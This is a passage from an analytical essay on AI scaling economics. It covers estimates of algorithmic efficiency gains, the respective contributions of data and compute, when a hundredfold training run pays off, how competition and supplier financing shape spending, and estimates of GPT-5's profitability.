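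That supports the second premise well up to 2023, but the statistics are shaky. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the richest developers also have the best methods, the fit can attribute gains from methods to compute, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated, an objection that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls potentially devastating.

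In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round the problem in two steps, using the framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in place of loss. They first looked at families of Llama models, because Meta used one recipe for every size in a family and differences within it should come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They then found that the best models were gaining 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute would predict. The yearly saving is

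*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the model family. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, a gain of 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line to the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and it includes post-training. Catch-up progress means reaching an existing level of capability with less compute, which is easier than reaching a new level, partly because the second developer can train on the first one's outputs. Lines fitted to a few models are also very sensitive to single cases. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Over a full year, that pace would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, which Epoch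 AI sensibly does not treat as real progress.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain from methods | Range | Compute's share if compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 59% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark capability of leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× | 47% |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Informed guess, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 41% |
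| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | 28% to 37% |

Similar estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three well-known figures of 3× or 4× a year and notes that one concerns the cost of running models and the other two concern training.

### Two steps at OpenAI

A yearly average is a poor guide to a particular model. The scores in Ho, Denain and colleagues allow a rough check on two steps where the compute is at least partly known. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65. With their slope, a tenfold increase in compute would add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute and gained 0.49, so scale alone would explain about 80% of that step. GPT-5 gained another 0.56 with less compute than GPT-4.5,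 so training scale explains none of that gain.

The slope comes from another company's models, so the 80% could easily be 60% or 90%. But OpenAI's own figures support a similar conclusion. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the pretraining loss on its internal test text at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz found hardly any difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period charted, which can shift the loss by itself. The chart also doesn't show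 whether the recent fall came from more compute, better text or better methods.

### Methods that need scale

The proportion of compute that a better method saves probably depends on the size of the model, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), although all the estimates above assume it doesn't. The researchers tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to its sources by training small models and removing one modern improvement at a time. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers favoured before 2017, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for innovations the researchers couldn't test, the total gain stayed under 100-fold.

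Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage keeps growing. Epoch AI reports that in the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The thirtyfold increase in compute quadrupled the advantage without any new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

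- 352× from replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7× from switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data
- 2.6× from everything else

The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might bring a gain of about 20×.

A developer with a 2012 compute budget would have got a small part of the 41% that the worked example attributes to methods. Similarly, a developer who had scaled up LSTMs would have needed thousands of times more compute to match the transformers of 2023. Dividing the gain into percentages hides the fact that more compute and better methods each made the other more valuable.

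*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *A* = 100 and *T* = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving the methods tenfold changes nothing, because the model is too small to use the improvement. Increasing compute tenfold instead raises capability to 100 × 100 = 10,000. The usual residual, capability divided by compute, would then rise from 10 to 100, which would look like a tenfold improvement in methods even though the methods hadn't changed.

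The evidence is thin at large scales. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put less work into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for the LSTMs could shrink the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that improve a model of fixed size, and might find some. The experiments can't settle this, because nobody has observed a decade of well-funded AI research on a flat compute budget.

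### The compute behind the methods

Finding a better method also takes compute, none of which counts as training compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much compute this omits at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They compared the disclosed research spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models released about a quarter later.

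| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For each dollar that OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent about nine more on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs, but that share depends largely on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without that model's family. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the split is probably less lopsided in FLOP than in dollars.

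Even so, much of the gain credited to methods also depends on compute. A company that cut its chip budget would lose experiments as well as final runs, and would probably find fewer improvements. Small tests don't fully replace large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post from a University of Chicago team, reviewed past research and concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer is a partial exception, because its first published run was small and most of the compute went into finding out how well it worked at larger scales.

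### Better data

A model can also improve by learning from better text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from better algorithms, since both let a model reach the same loss with less training. But algorithms seem to have changed too little to explain the higher estimates on their own. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the later model's methods would be a million times as efficient, yet the two networks don't look that different.

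Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the difference, although he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more again, in reinforcement learning and new network designs. Developers used to train on whatever they could scrape from the web, but now they filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add material written by other models. They also pay a great deal for data, and one data company, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

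Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took the open model recipes published between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and paired them with datasets from the same years. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. One of the newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to pick out text likely to improve a model. Better data helped more than better recipes. But the experiment was fairly small, so it would understate the value of recipes if they help mainly at scale, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, so filtering alone won't produce a millionfold gain.

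Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can save much more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT's ability for about 3% of its training compute. Open models catch up with leading ones in about four months, by Epoch AI's count. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel sees this speed as a sign that data is what drives progress. A rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public service, but not its training tricks.

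I find this argument persuasive about catching up, but less so about the frontier. DistilBERT needed little training compute because BERT had already been trained, and its compute figure leaves out BERT's training. The same goes for reinforcement learning, which Patel describes as using compute to make synthetic data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Better data is a third cause of the gain. The Epoch AI newsletter suggests that it's probably a better explanation than methods that need scale for why capability rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But a good part of that data comes from compute that the usual accounts leave out.

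### Whether scaling needs repeated efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, turns the relation around. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so, Lu argues, scaling can continue only if hardware, software and methods keep making compute cheaper to supply. Suppose a developer has the same energy budget every year, and the amount of useful training work per unit of energy doubles β times a year. The total compute accumulated after *t* years, relative to the starting amount *C*₀, is

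*C*(*t*) ÷ *C*₀ = 1 + (2^(β*t*) − 1) ÷ (β × ln 2)

Setting this equal to 100 gives the time to a hundredfold increase:

| Doublings a year | Where the rate comes from | Years to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No improvement | 99 |
| 0.5 | Moore's law, one doubling in two years | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | Methods for recognising images, 2012–2019 | 7.6 |
| 1.43 | Methods for language models, one doubling in 8.4 months | 4.6 |

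Lu is clearly right that scaling would nearly stop on a flat budget without efficiency gains, but "required" is too strong a word for a period in which larger budgets supplied most of the growth in compute. Physical compute has grown a hundredfold in 2.9 years, faster than in any row of the table, because developers kept spending more. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, cheaper chips supply only 1.4× of the 5× yearly growth, and larger budgets supply the other 3.5×, or nearly 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

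Lu's main chart also makes the returns look worse than they probably are. With its exponent of 0.063, halving the reducible loss takes about 60,000 times the compute, compared with about 50 times under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

Lu's argument gets stronger as budgets get larger. Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million, so a run a hundred times as large would cost $49 billion at the same prices. If chips keep improving at the rate above, it would cost about $18 billion in 2.9 years. If methods also improve 3× a year, a developer could by then get a hundredfold increase in *effective* compute for about $800 million. Efficiency gains may not be strictly necessary, but without them the next step would cost many times more than the last one.

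That last figure is correct only if methods improve 3× a year regardless of what happens to compute. Lu's formula likewise has efficiency doubling on schedule while the budget stays flat. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the past gain in efficiency came only because models kept getting larger. A developer who spends $800 million and waits for better methods to supply the rest might then get considerably less than a hundredfold increase.

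## When a much larger training run is a sound purchase

The third premise of the scaling argument is that profitable AI companies will buy the next hundredfold scale-up as an ordinary investment, even for tens of billions of dollars. Whether the purchase makes sense depends on how much more the larger model would earn than a smaller one. That difference can be too small to justify the cost, even for a company that already makes a lot of money from AI.

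### The condition for a hundredfold step

Suppose a developer pays *c* for a training run and earns a gross profit of *G* from the model over the whole time it sells it. For its next model, it can repeat a run of the same size or do one with a hundred times the compute. Suppose also that gross profit grows as compute to the power *e*, so the larger model earns 100^*e* × *G*. At constant prices the larger run costs 100*c*. The extra gross profit is then (100^*e* − 1) × *G* and the extra cost is 99*c*, so the step pays when

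(100^*e* − 1) × *G* > 99 × *c*

| *e* | A hundredfold increase multiplies gross profit by | It beats repeating the present run if *G* exceeds | Its last dollar also pays if *G* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | *c* | *c* |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2.6*c* | 3.1*c* |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11*c* | 20*c* |

The real value of *e* is unknown, but these illustrative cases show why high profit alone doesn't justify the step. A company that spends $500 million on a run and earns $2.5 billion in gross profit from it clears $2 billion, four times its outlay. If *e* is 0.5, a run a hundred times as large would earn $25 billion in gross profit but cost $50 billion. The most profitable run would be about six times the original size, costing $3.1 billion and clearing another $3.1 billion.

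The last column of the table is stricter because a hundredfold run can beat the present one and still be too big. The right size depends on the return on the last dollar spent. *AI for AI* (2026), which models the construction of power supply for data centres, has the same result for electricity. Investment stops once the next plant would add too little, however valuable the whole portfolio is.

OpenAI's figures suggest a high value of *e*, but they are weak evidence about the return on a single training run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to a projected 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Both grew about tenfold, which would put *e* near 1. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), presented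 the figures as evidence that compute drives revenue. But much of that capacity serves customers, and a company with ten times the customers needs more chips whether or not its models have improved. The figures also cover revenue rather than gross profit.

Another approach is to work out how much each gain in capability would have to add to gross profit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an estimate, based on Epoch AI's work, that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points each time compute grows 2.7-fold. A hundredfold increase would then add about 30 points. Each point would have to raise gross profit by about 17% for *e* to equal 1, or by about 8% for *e* to equal 0.5.

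Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same marginal reasoning when he told Patel in February 2026 why a developer wouldn't put everything into training. In his hypothetical, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. Moving another $20 billion into training would make the next model only 1.4 times as large. By the estimate above, that would raise its index score by about two points. Amodei thought the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

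The exponent probably changes along the way too. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a user gets nothing from a model until it is reliable enough to adopt. After that, the benefit is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the model's scale divided by the minimum the user needs. A hundredfold increase that takes *R* from 0.01 to 1 is worth nothing to the user. The next one, from 1 to 100, brings 99% of the maximum benefit, and the one after that brings less than 1%. Shulman's self-driving cars face a threshold of this kind. A developer serving many kinds of customer gets a smoother curve, but it can't assume that the next scale-up will return as much as the last.

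### Cheaper chips, the cost of capital and a short selling life

Scaling up a $500 million run a hundredfold costs $50 billion at constant prices. If chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, three years of improvement cut the cost by a factor of 2.46, to about $20 billion. Epoch AI estimates a faster improvement of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which would cut the cost to about $15 billion over the same period. Nvidia's GB300, for example, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. But the total also includes buildings and electricity, which don't get cheaper at that rate, so $20 billion is a reasonable figure to work with.

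Cheaper chips make the condition easier to meet. If *e* is 0.5, gross profit would have to exceed about 4.5 times *today's* cost of the smaller run, instead of 11 times. But the developer has to wait three years for that price, and the smaller model it could have trained instead will be worth much less by then.

The developer also pays long before it earns. If investors want 15% a year and the gross profit arrives, on average, 18 months after the developer pays for the run, the $20 billion run must bring in about $25 billion of gross profit. If the model sells well for a year, the developer has that year to earn it. If rivals match the model after four months, which is about how long open models take to catch up with leading ones, the developer must earn gross profit at a rate of $75 billion a year while it is ahead.

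Patel put the selling life even lower, telling Amodei that a leading company that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds an economic model of the industry on this idea. In it, an AI model's profitability depends on its lead over competitors, so even the market leader's product loses value quickly if the leader stops improving it. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

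Four months is probably too pessimistic for most products, since customers don't all switch as soon as a cheaper model matches the one they use. But a developer still has to recover the cost of a training run much faster than the cost of a data centre, because the run produces only one generation of models and the data centre can serve several.

### What a profit-maximizing monopolist would do

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) combines scaling laws with the standard economics of a firm. It assumes that one company has the whole market.

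1. Each customer needs a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. A number γ sets how quickly new customers become scarce as quality *q* rises. With γ = −1, the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. With γ = 0, it rises only with the logarithm of quality.
2. The price per token is ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*. Here *f*(*q*) is the effect of quality from step 1, *t* is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ describe the market. Selling more tokens lowers the price.
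3. Quality is the smaller of *an*^α and *bd*^β, where *n* is the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. More parameters are useless without more data, and the reverse. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how good the training methods are, and both exponents are about 0.3.
4. Training costs 6*nd* ÷ *E* and serving customers costs 2*nt* ÷ *E*, where *E* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Data are free.
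5. The company chooses *n*, *d* and *t* to maximize profit.

For any given model, the best number of tokens to sell is (ω*f*(*q*) − 2*n*/*E*) ÷ 2δ. Substituting that into revenue minus costs gives

profit = (ω*f*(*q*) − 2*n*/*E*)² ÷ 4δ − 6*nd*/*E*

The first term is gross profit and the second is the cost of training. A larger model has higher quality, but each token costs more to serve. The cost of training grows with the square of the model's size, because parameters and data have to grow together.

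With γ = −1, the value most favourable to scaling that Hao and Merrill allow, gross profit grows roughly with the square of quality once quality is well above the minimum. Quality grows with compute to the power 0.15, so *e* is about 0.3, leaving out the cost of serving. A hundredfold increase in compute would only quadruple gross profit, so *G* would have to exceed 33*c* to justify it. In this economic model, spending rises over the years because better chips and methods make a somewhat larger run worthwhile each year, but success with the current AI model would almost never justify a hundredfold jump.

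Hao and Merrill then ask whether the industry's actual growth could be profitable. They take three yearly growth rates from Epoch AI: 5× for training compute, 1.37× for computation per dollar and 3× for the efficiency of methods. They put the upper limit on profitable growth in training compute at 7.59× a year if γ = −1 and 4.11× if γ = 0, which they treat as a reasonable default. They conclude that training compute, at 5×, is growing too fast under that default, but find that this rate would be justified at γ = −0.77, where demand barely diminishes with quality.

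That comparison has two problems, which have opposite effects on the result. The first is that the limits apply to dollars, whereas the 5× counts operations. With chips improving 1.37× a year, a fivefold increase in operations needs only 3.65 times the money, which is under the 4.11× limit.

The other problem is that the paper overstates the gain from better methods. A threefold improvement in efficiency has the same effect as tripling compute. With exponents of 0.3, that raises quality by 18%. Hao and Merrill instead multiply *a* and *b* by √3 each year, which raises quality by 73%.

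| Version of demand | Limit on yearly growth in the paper | Limit with an 18% yearly gain in quality | Actual growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = −1 | 7.6× | 2.9× | 3.65× |
| γ = 0 | 4.1× | 1.9× | 3.65× |

With both corrections, spending on training has grown faster than the model can justify in either version.

That doesn't prove that developers are overspending, because the model holds ω and δ fixed, which means that the market for a given quality always stays the same size. In reality, many companies are only now learning to use models that they could have bought a year ago. With γ = −1 and serving costs left out, the present growth in spending would be profitable if the market at any given quality grew about 1.6-fold a year. That growth is easy to believe for a young industry, but much harder to believe for one that already sells to most large companies.

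The answer also changes if text runs out. If the amount of data is fixed, so is the best model size, and cheaper chips *reduce* the profitable amount to spend on training. If data can grow but chips stop improving, the paper's limits fall to 4.66× and 3× a year, even before the correction for methods. Sam Altman's claim that the value of intelligence rises super-exponentially would, if true, justify much more spending. Modelling it would require demand to rise more than proportionally with quality, an assumption Hao and Merrill call unconventional and leave out.

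The monopoly assumption probably overstates the return on scaling, because a monopolist keeps customers that a rival might have taken. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI growth and renewable energy, extends its model from one developer to two and finds that competition can lower the private return on added capability.

### Cheap models that catch up

In Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the competition comes from developers with very small budgets. One developer spends $1,000 on every model. The other starts with the same budget and raises it 3.57-fold each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4× a year and methods that improve 2.8×. The frontier developer's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year and the cheap developer's 3.9-fold. Both follow a Chinchilla-type curve, so the gap between their losses after *t* years is

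gap = *A* × (3.92^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − *A* × (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)

where *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP, and *A* is 1,070. At first the frontier model pulls away. Later it has so little reducible loss left that even enormous spending barely improves it, while the cheap model still has room to improve.

| Years | Cheap budget | Frontier budget | Gap in loss |
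|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (peak) | $1,000 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The last row is impossible, since $110 trillion is roughly the world's yearly output. But the result for the cheap model doesn't depend on the frontier developer continuing to spend like that. The gap hardly changed when the team assumed that investment growth slows or stops after five years. They also considered users who only want to run a model. If the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, someone with a fixed budget can soon afford to run the best one.

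The timing depends heavily on the scaling exponent. With the flatter curve from Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three. The evidence from real models is weak. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But among models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. Scores on a test capped at 100% will also converge eventually, whether or not the models become equally useful.

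The assumption that both developers benefit equally from better methods is also doubtful. The LSTM experiments, which Gundlach also led, suggested that most of the gain from methods appears only at large scale. If so, a developer with $1,000 would get much less than 2.8× a year. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that aren't in human text, or for contests decided by a small advantage.

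*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, makes the argument more useful to an investor. It compares two hypothetical software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually become good enough for this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible. Job length has no upper limit, so the larger model keeps its advantage. The paper proves that cheap models always catch up on a measure with a ceiling. On most measures without one, cheap models catch up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

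Halving a model's error rate on each step doubles the length of job it can finish, and Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. A developer considering a hundredfold increase therefore needs to know how many of its customers will pay for a model that can finish jobs twice as long, and how many were already satisfied. Ranking first can also bring in revenue, because a government contract, for example, might go entirely to the best model even if the runner-up is almost as good.

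In Hao and Merrill's model, customers start paying when an AI model reaches the quality they need, and they keep paying. But most of them have a reason to leave once a cheap model is also good enough. A frontier developer earns its high margins from jobs that its model can do and cheap ones can't yet. A hundredfold scale-up is worth buying if it brings in enough new jobs like these and the developer can earn enough from them before cheap models can do them too.

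### Rivals, prizes and suppliers

Competition can force a developer to spend, because it may otherwise lose the business it has. With *e* at 0.5, a threefold scale-up normally requires *G* to exceed 2.7*c*. If the alternative is to lose every customer and close, a *G* of 1.7*c* is enough. The same threat barely lowers the requirement for a hundredfold scale-up, from 11*c* to 10*c*, because the business at risk is small next to the bill. Rivalry is therefore a good explanation for a series of moderate increases but not for a single enormous one. These figures assume that the developer gets the full benefit of its larger model. If every rival scales up too, they may all pay three times as much to keep the customers they had.

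Rivalry doesn't always lead to more spending. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites older models of research races in which companies watch each other's progress and those that fall behind become discouraged. Amodei expects the industry to settle at three or four companies, as in cloud computing, because entering costs so much. A few competing firms can each choose how much to produce and still earn a profit, which economists call a Cournot equilibrium. Amodei added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should help margins. Patel countered that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI methods. The four-month catch-up time supports Patel's view, although catching up on benchmarks is easier than winning over another company's customers.

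A very large possible payoff can justify almost any run on paper. Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year, a thousand times the cost of a $50 billion run. Suppose a developer thinks a $20 billion run has a 1% chance of producing a system worth $3 trillion to it. The expected value is $30 billion, so the run looks worth buying. If the chance is really 0.5%, the expected value is $15 billion, which is less than the run costs. No company can tell from its accounts which probability is right. The developer may sincerely be seeking profit, but this is a different kind of decision from one based on sales of its last model.

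Competition for such a prize can also use up its value. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the theory of patent races to AI companies and separates the effect of the contest from the effects of discounting and of the danger that racing creates for everyone. In a simple race, three equal companies competing for a $60 billion prize each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each can justify spending $20 billion. If all three do, they spend $60 billion in total, the full value of a prize that only one of them wins.

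Suppliers can make the purchase easier by financing it. In a common arrangement, a chip maker or data-centre company invests up front and the developer repays it as revenue grows. Anthropic has made some of these deals, according to TechYes' *Anthropic ai bubble warning*, which repeats press coverage of an Amodei interview. Amodei saw nothing wrong with them in principle, but warned that a company could overextend itself by making so many that it needed $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

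Such a deal can change the decision. Suppose a run costs $20 billion and has an even chance of earning $30 billion or $5 billion in gross profit. The average is $17.5 billion, which is less than the cost, so a developer using its own money should refuse. Now suppose a supplier lends $15 billion of the cost and can be repaid only from what the model earns.

- If the model succeeds, the developer repays the loan and clears $10 billion.
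- If it fails, the developer loses its own $5 billion and the supplier loses $10 billion.

On average the developer gains $2.5 billion, so it buys. The supplier loses an average of $5 billion on the loan but still comes out ahead if its profit on the chips it sells for the run is larger than that, which is quite plausible given Nvidia's high margins. Both companies are pursuing profit, but the developer is buying a run that it would turn down if it had to bear all the risk.

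Long loans are also risky. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that a data centre may stop being useful before its loans are repaid if new chips make the old ones uncompetitive. It compares this to the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid around 2000, which eventually proved useful, but often too late for the people who had paid for them.

### Why developers buy in smaller steps

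Nobody has to buy a hundredfold increase all at once. Developers can scale up by 3× to 10×, sell the resulting model, and then decide on the next step. Smaller steps are easier to justify at the start:

| Size of step | *G* must exceed, if *e* = 0.8 | *G* must exceed, if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4*c* | 2.7*c* |
| 10× | 1.7*c* | 4.2*c* |
| 100× | 2.6*c* | 11*c* |

A smaller step can also reveal that the next one isn't worth taking. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and *G* is 11*c*, just enough for a hundredfold run to be as profitable as repeating the present one. The present run makes a profit of 10*c*. A tenfold run would earn about 35*c* and cost 10*c*, for a profit of 25*c*. Scaling up from tenfold to hundredfold would earn another 75*c* but cost another 90*c*. The hundredfold run matches the present one only because the extra profit from the first tenfold step offsets the loss from the second.

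Scaling up in steps is even more useful when the developer doesn't know *e*. Suppose *G* is 3*c*, and *e* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. With *c* at $500 million and constant prices, buying the hundredfold run outright makes a net $100 billion if *e* is 1 and loses $35 billion if it is 0.5. If the developer first buys a tenfold run and finds that *e* is 0.5, it loses about $260 million and can stop. If *e* is 1, it can still go on to the hundredfold run, though it will finish later and a rival may finish first. Engineers who plan power grids face a similar choice. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that planning models that allow only one chance to react can undervalue flexibility when uncertainty about demand resolves gradually.

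Amodei described the industry's finances in tenfold steps. In his stylized example, a model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. That leaves $3 billion in gross profit, or $2 billion after the cost of training. But the company is also spending $10 billion on the next model that year, so it reports a loss even though each model makes money. With *G* at 3*c*, the tenfold step pays if *e* is above 0.6, and a hundredfold step would pay if *e* were above 0.77. Neither calculation includes the cost of the experiments behind each model.

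OpenAI has already stopped after one of these steps, using a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It could change course because the same chips were useful for reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers.

A developer loses some of that freedom when it orders chips well in advance. Amodei said data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so companies have to guess their future revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If he assumed this would continue and committed to $1 trillion a year of compute from the end of 2027, revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company, as would a one-year delay in growth. Ordering too little is also risky. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that a developer that can't serve its customers may lose them. But a company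 that orders too little usually survives to buy more, so caution about the largest orders is sensible even for someone as confident about the technology as Amodei.

Scale-ups will eventually have to get smaller. Amodei estimated that the industry's compute was growing about 3× a year, which can't continue indefinitely even if AI raises economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, as he thought it might. He expects developers to end up spending roughly the same on each new model as on the last and relying on better methods for further gains.

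## What company accounts show about profitability

The third premise holds only if AI companies earn enough from their present models to justify the cost of larger ones. This raises three separate questions: whether serving a model earns money, whether a model repays the research behind it, and whether the company as a whole makes a profit. In Amodei's simplified example, a company reports a loss even though each of its models makes money, and Altman has made a similar claim about OpenAI. Outsiders could check such claims only against leaked and estimated figures until Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026.

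### GPT-5's four months

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) used press reports of OpenAI's finances to estimate whether GPT-5 had covered its costs. Because OpenAI doesn't publish results for individual models, they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion that July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth between those points, revenue averaged about $1.5 billion a month over the period, or $6.1 billion in total. To estimate the cost of serving, they started from a report that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and kept 33% of it after paying for inference compute, which puts the year's inference bill at $8.8 billion. They assigned 47% of that bill to GPT-5's period because it brought in 47% of the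 year's revenue.

| GPT-5's period as flagship | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference compute and other computing costs | 4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff who work on running the models | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| **Result before research** | **−0.1** |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | 5 |

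These figures include a March 2026 revision. After hearing from people familiar with the matter, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of serving costs and lowered their marketing estimate, which had included compute for free users. They put the gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) at about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even.

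The 30% estimate adds little to the reported 33% margin for the year, because it is essentially that figure minus some extra computing costs. If the report was wrong, so is the estimate. The margin also includes the cost of serving free users. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion of its 2025 inference bill on paying users and most of the rest on free ones. Its margin on paying users alone would have been about 66%.

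GPT-5 looks much less profitable once the cost of research is included. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on it began only after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development between then and GPT-5's launch. GPT-5 earned a little under $500 million a month in gross profit, so it would have needed about 11 months to cover that spending. OpenAI replaced it after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it even sooner.

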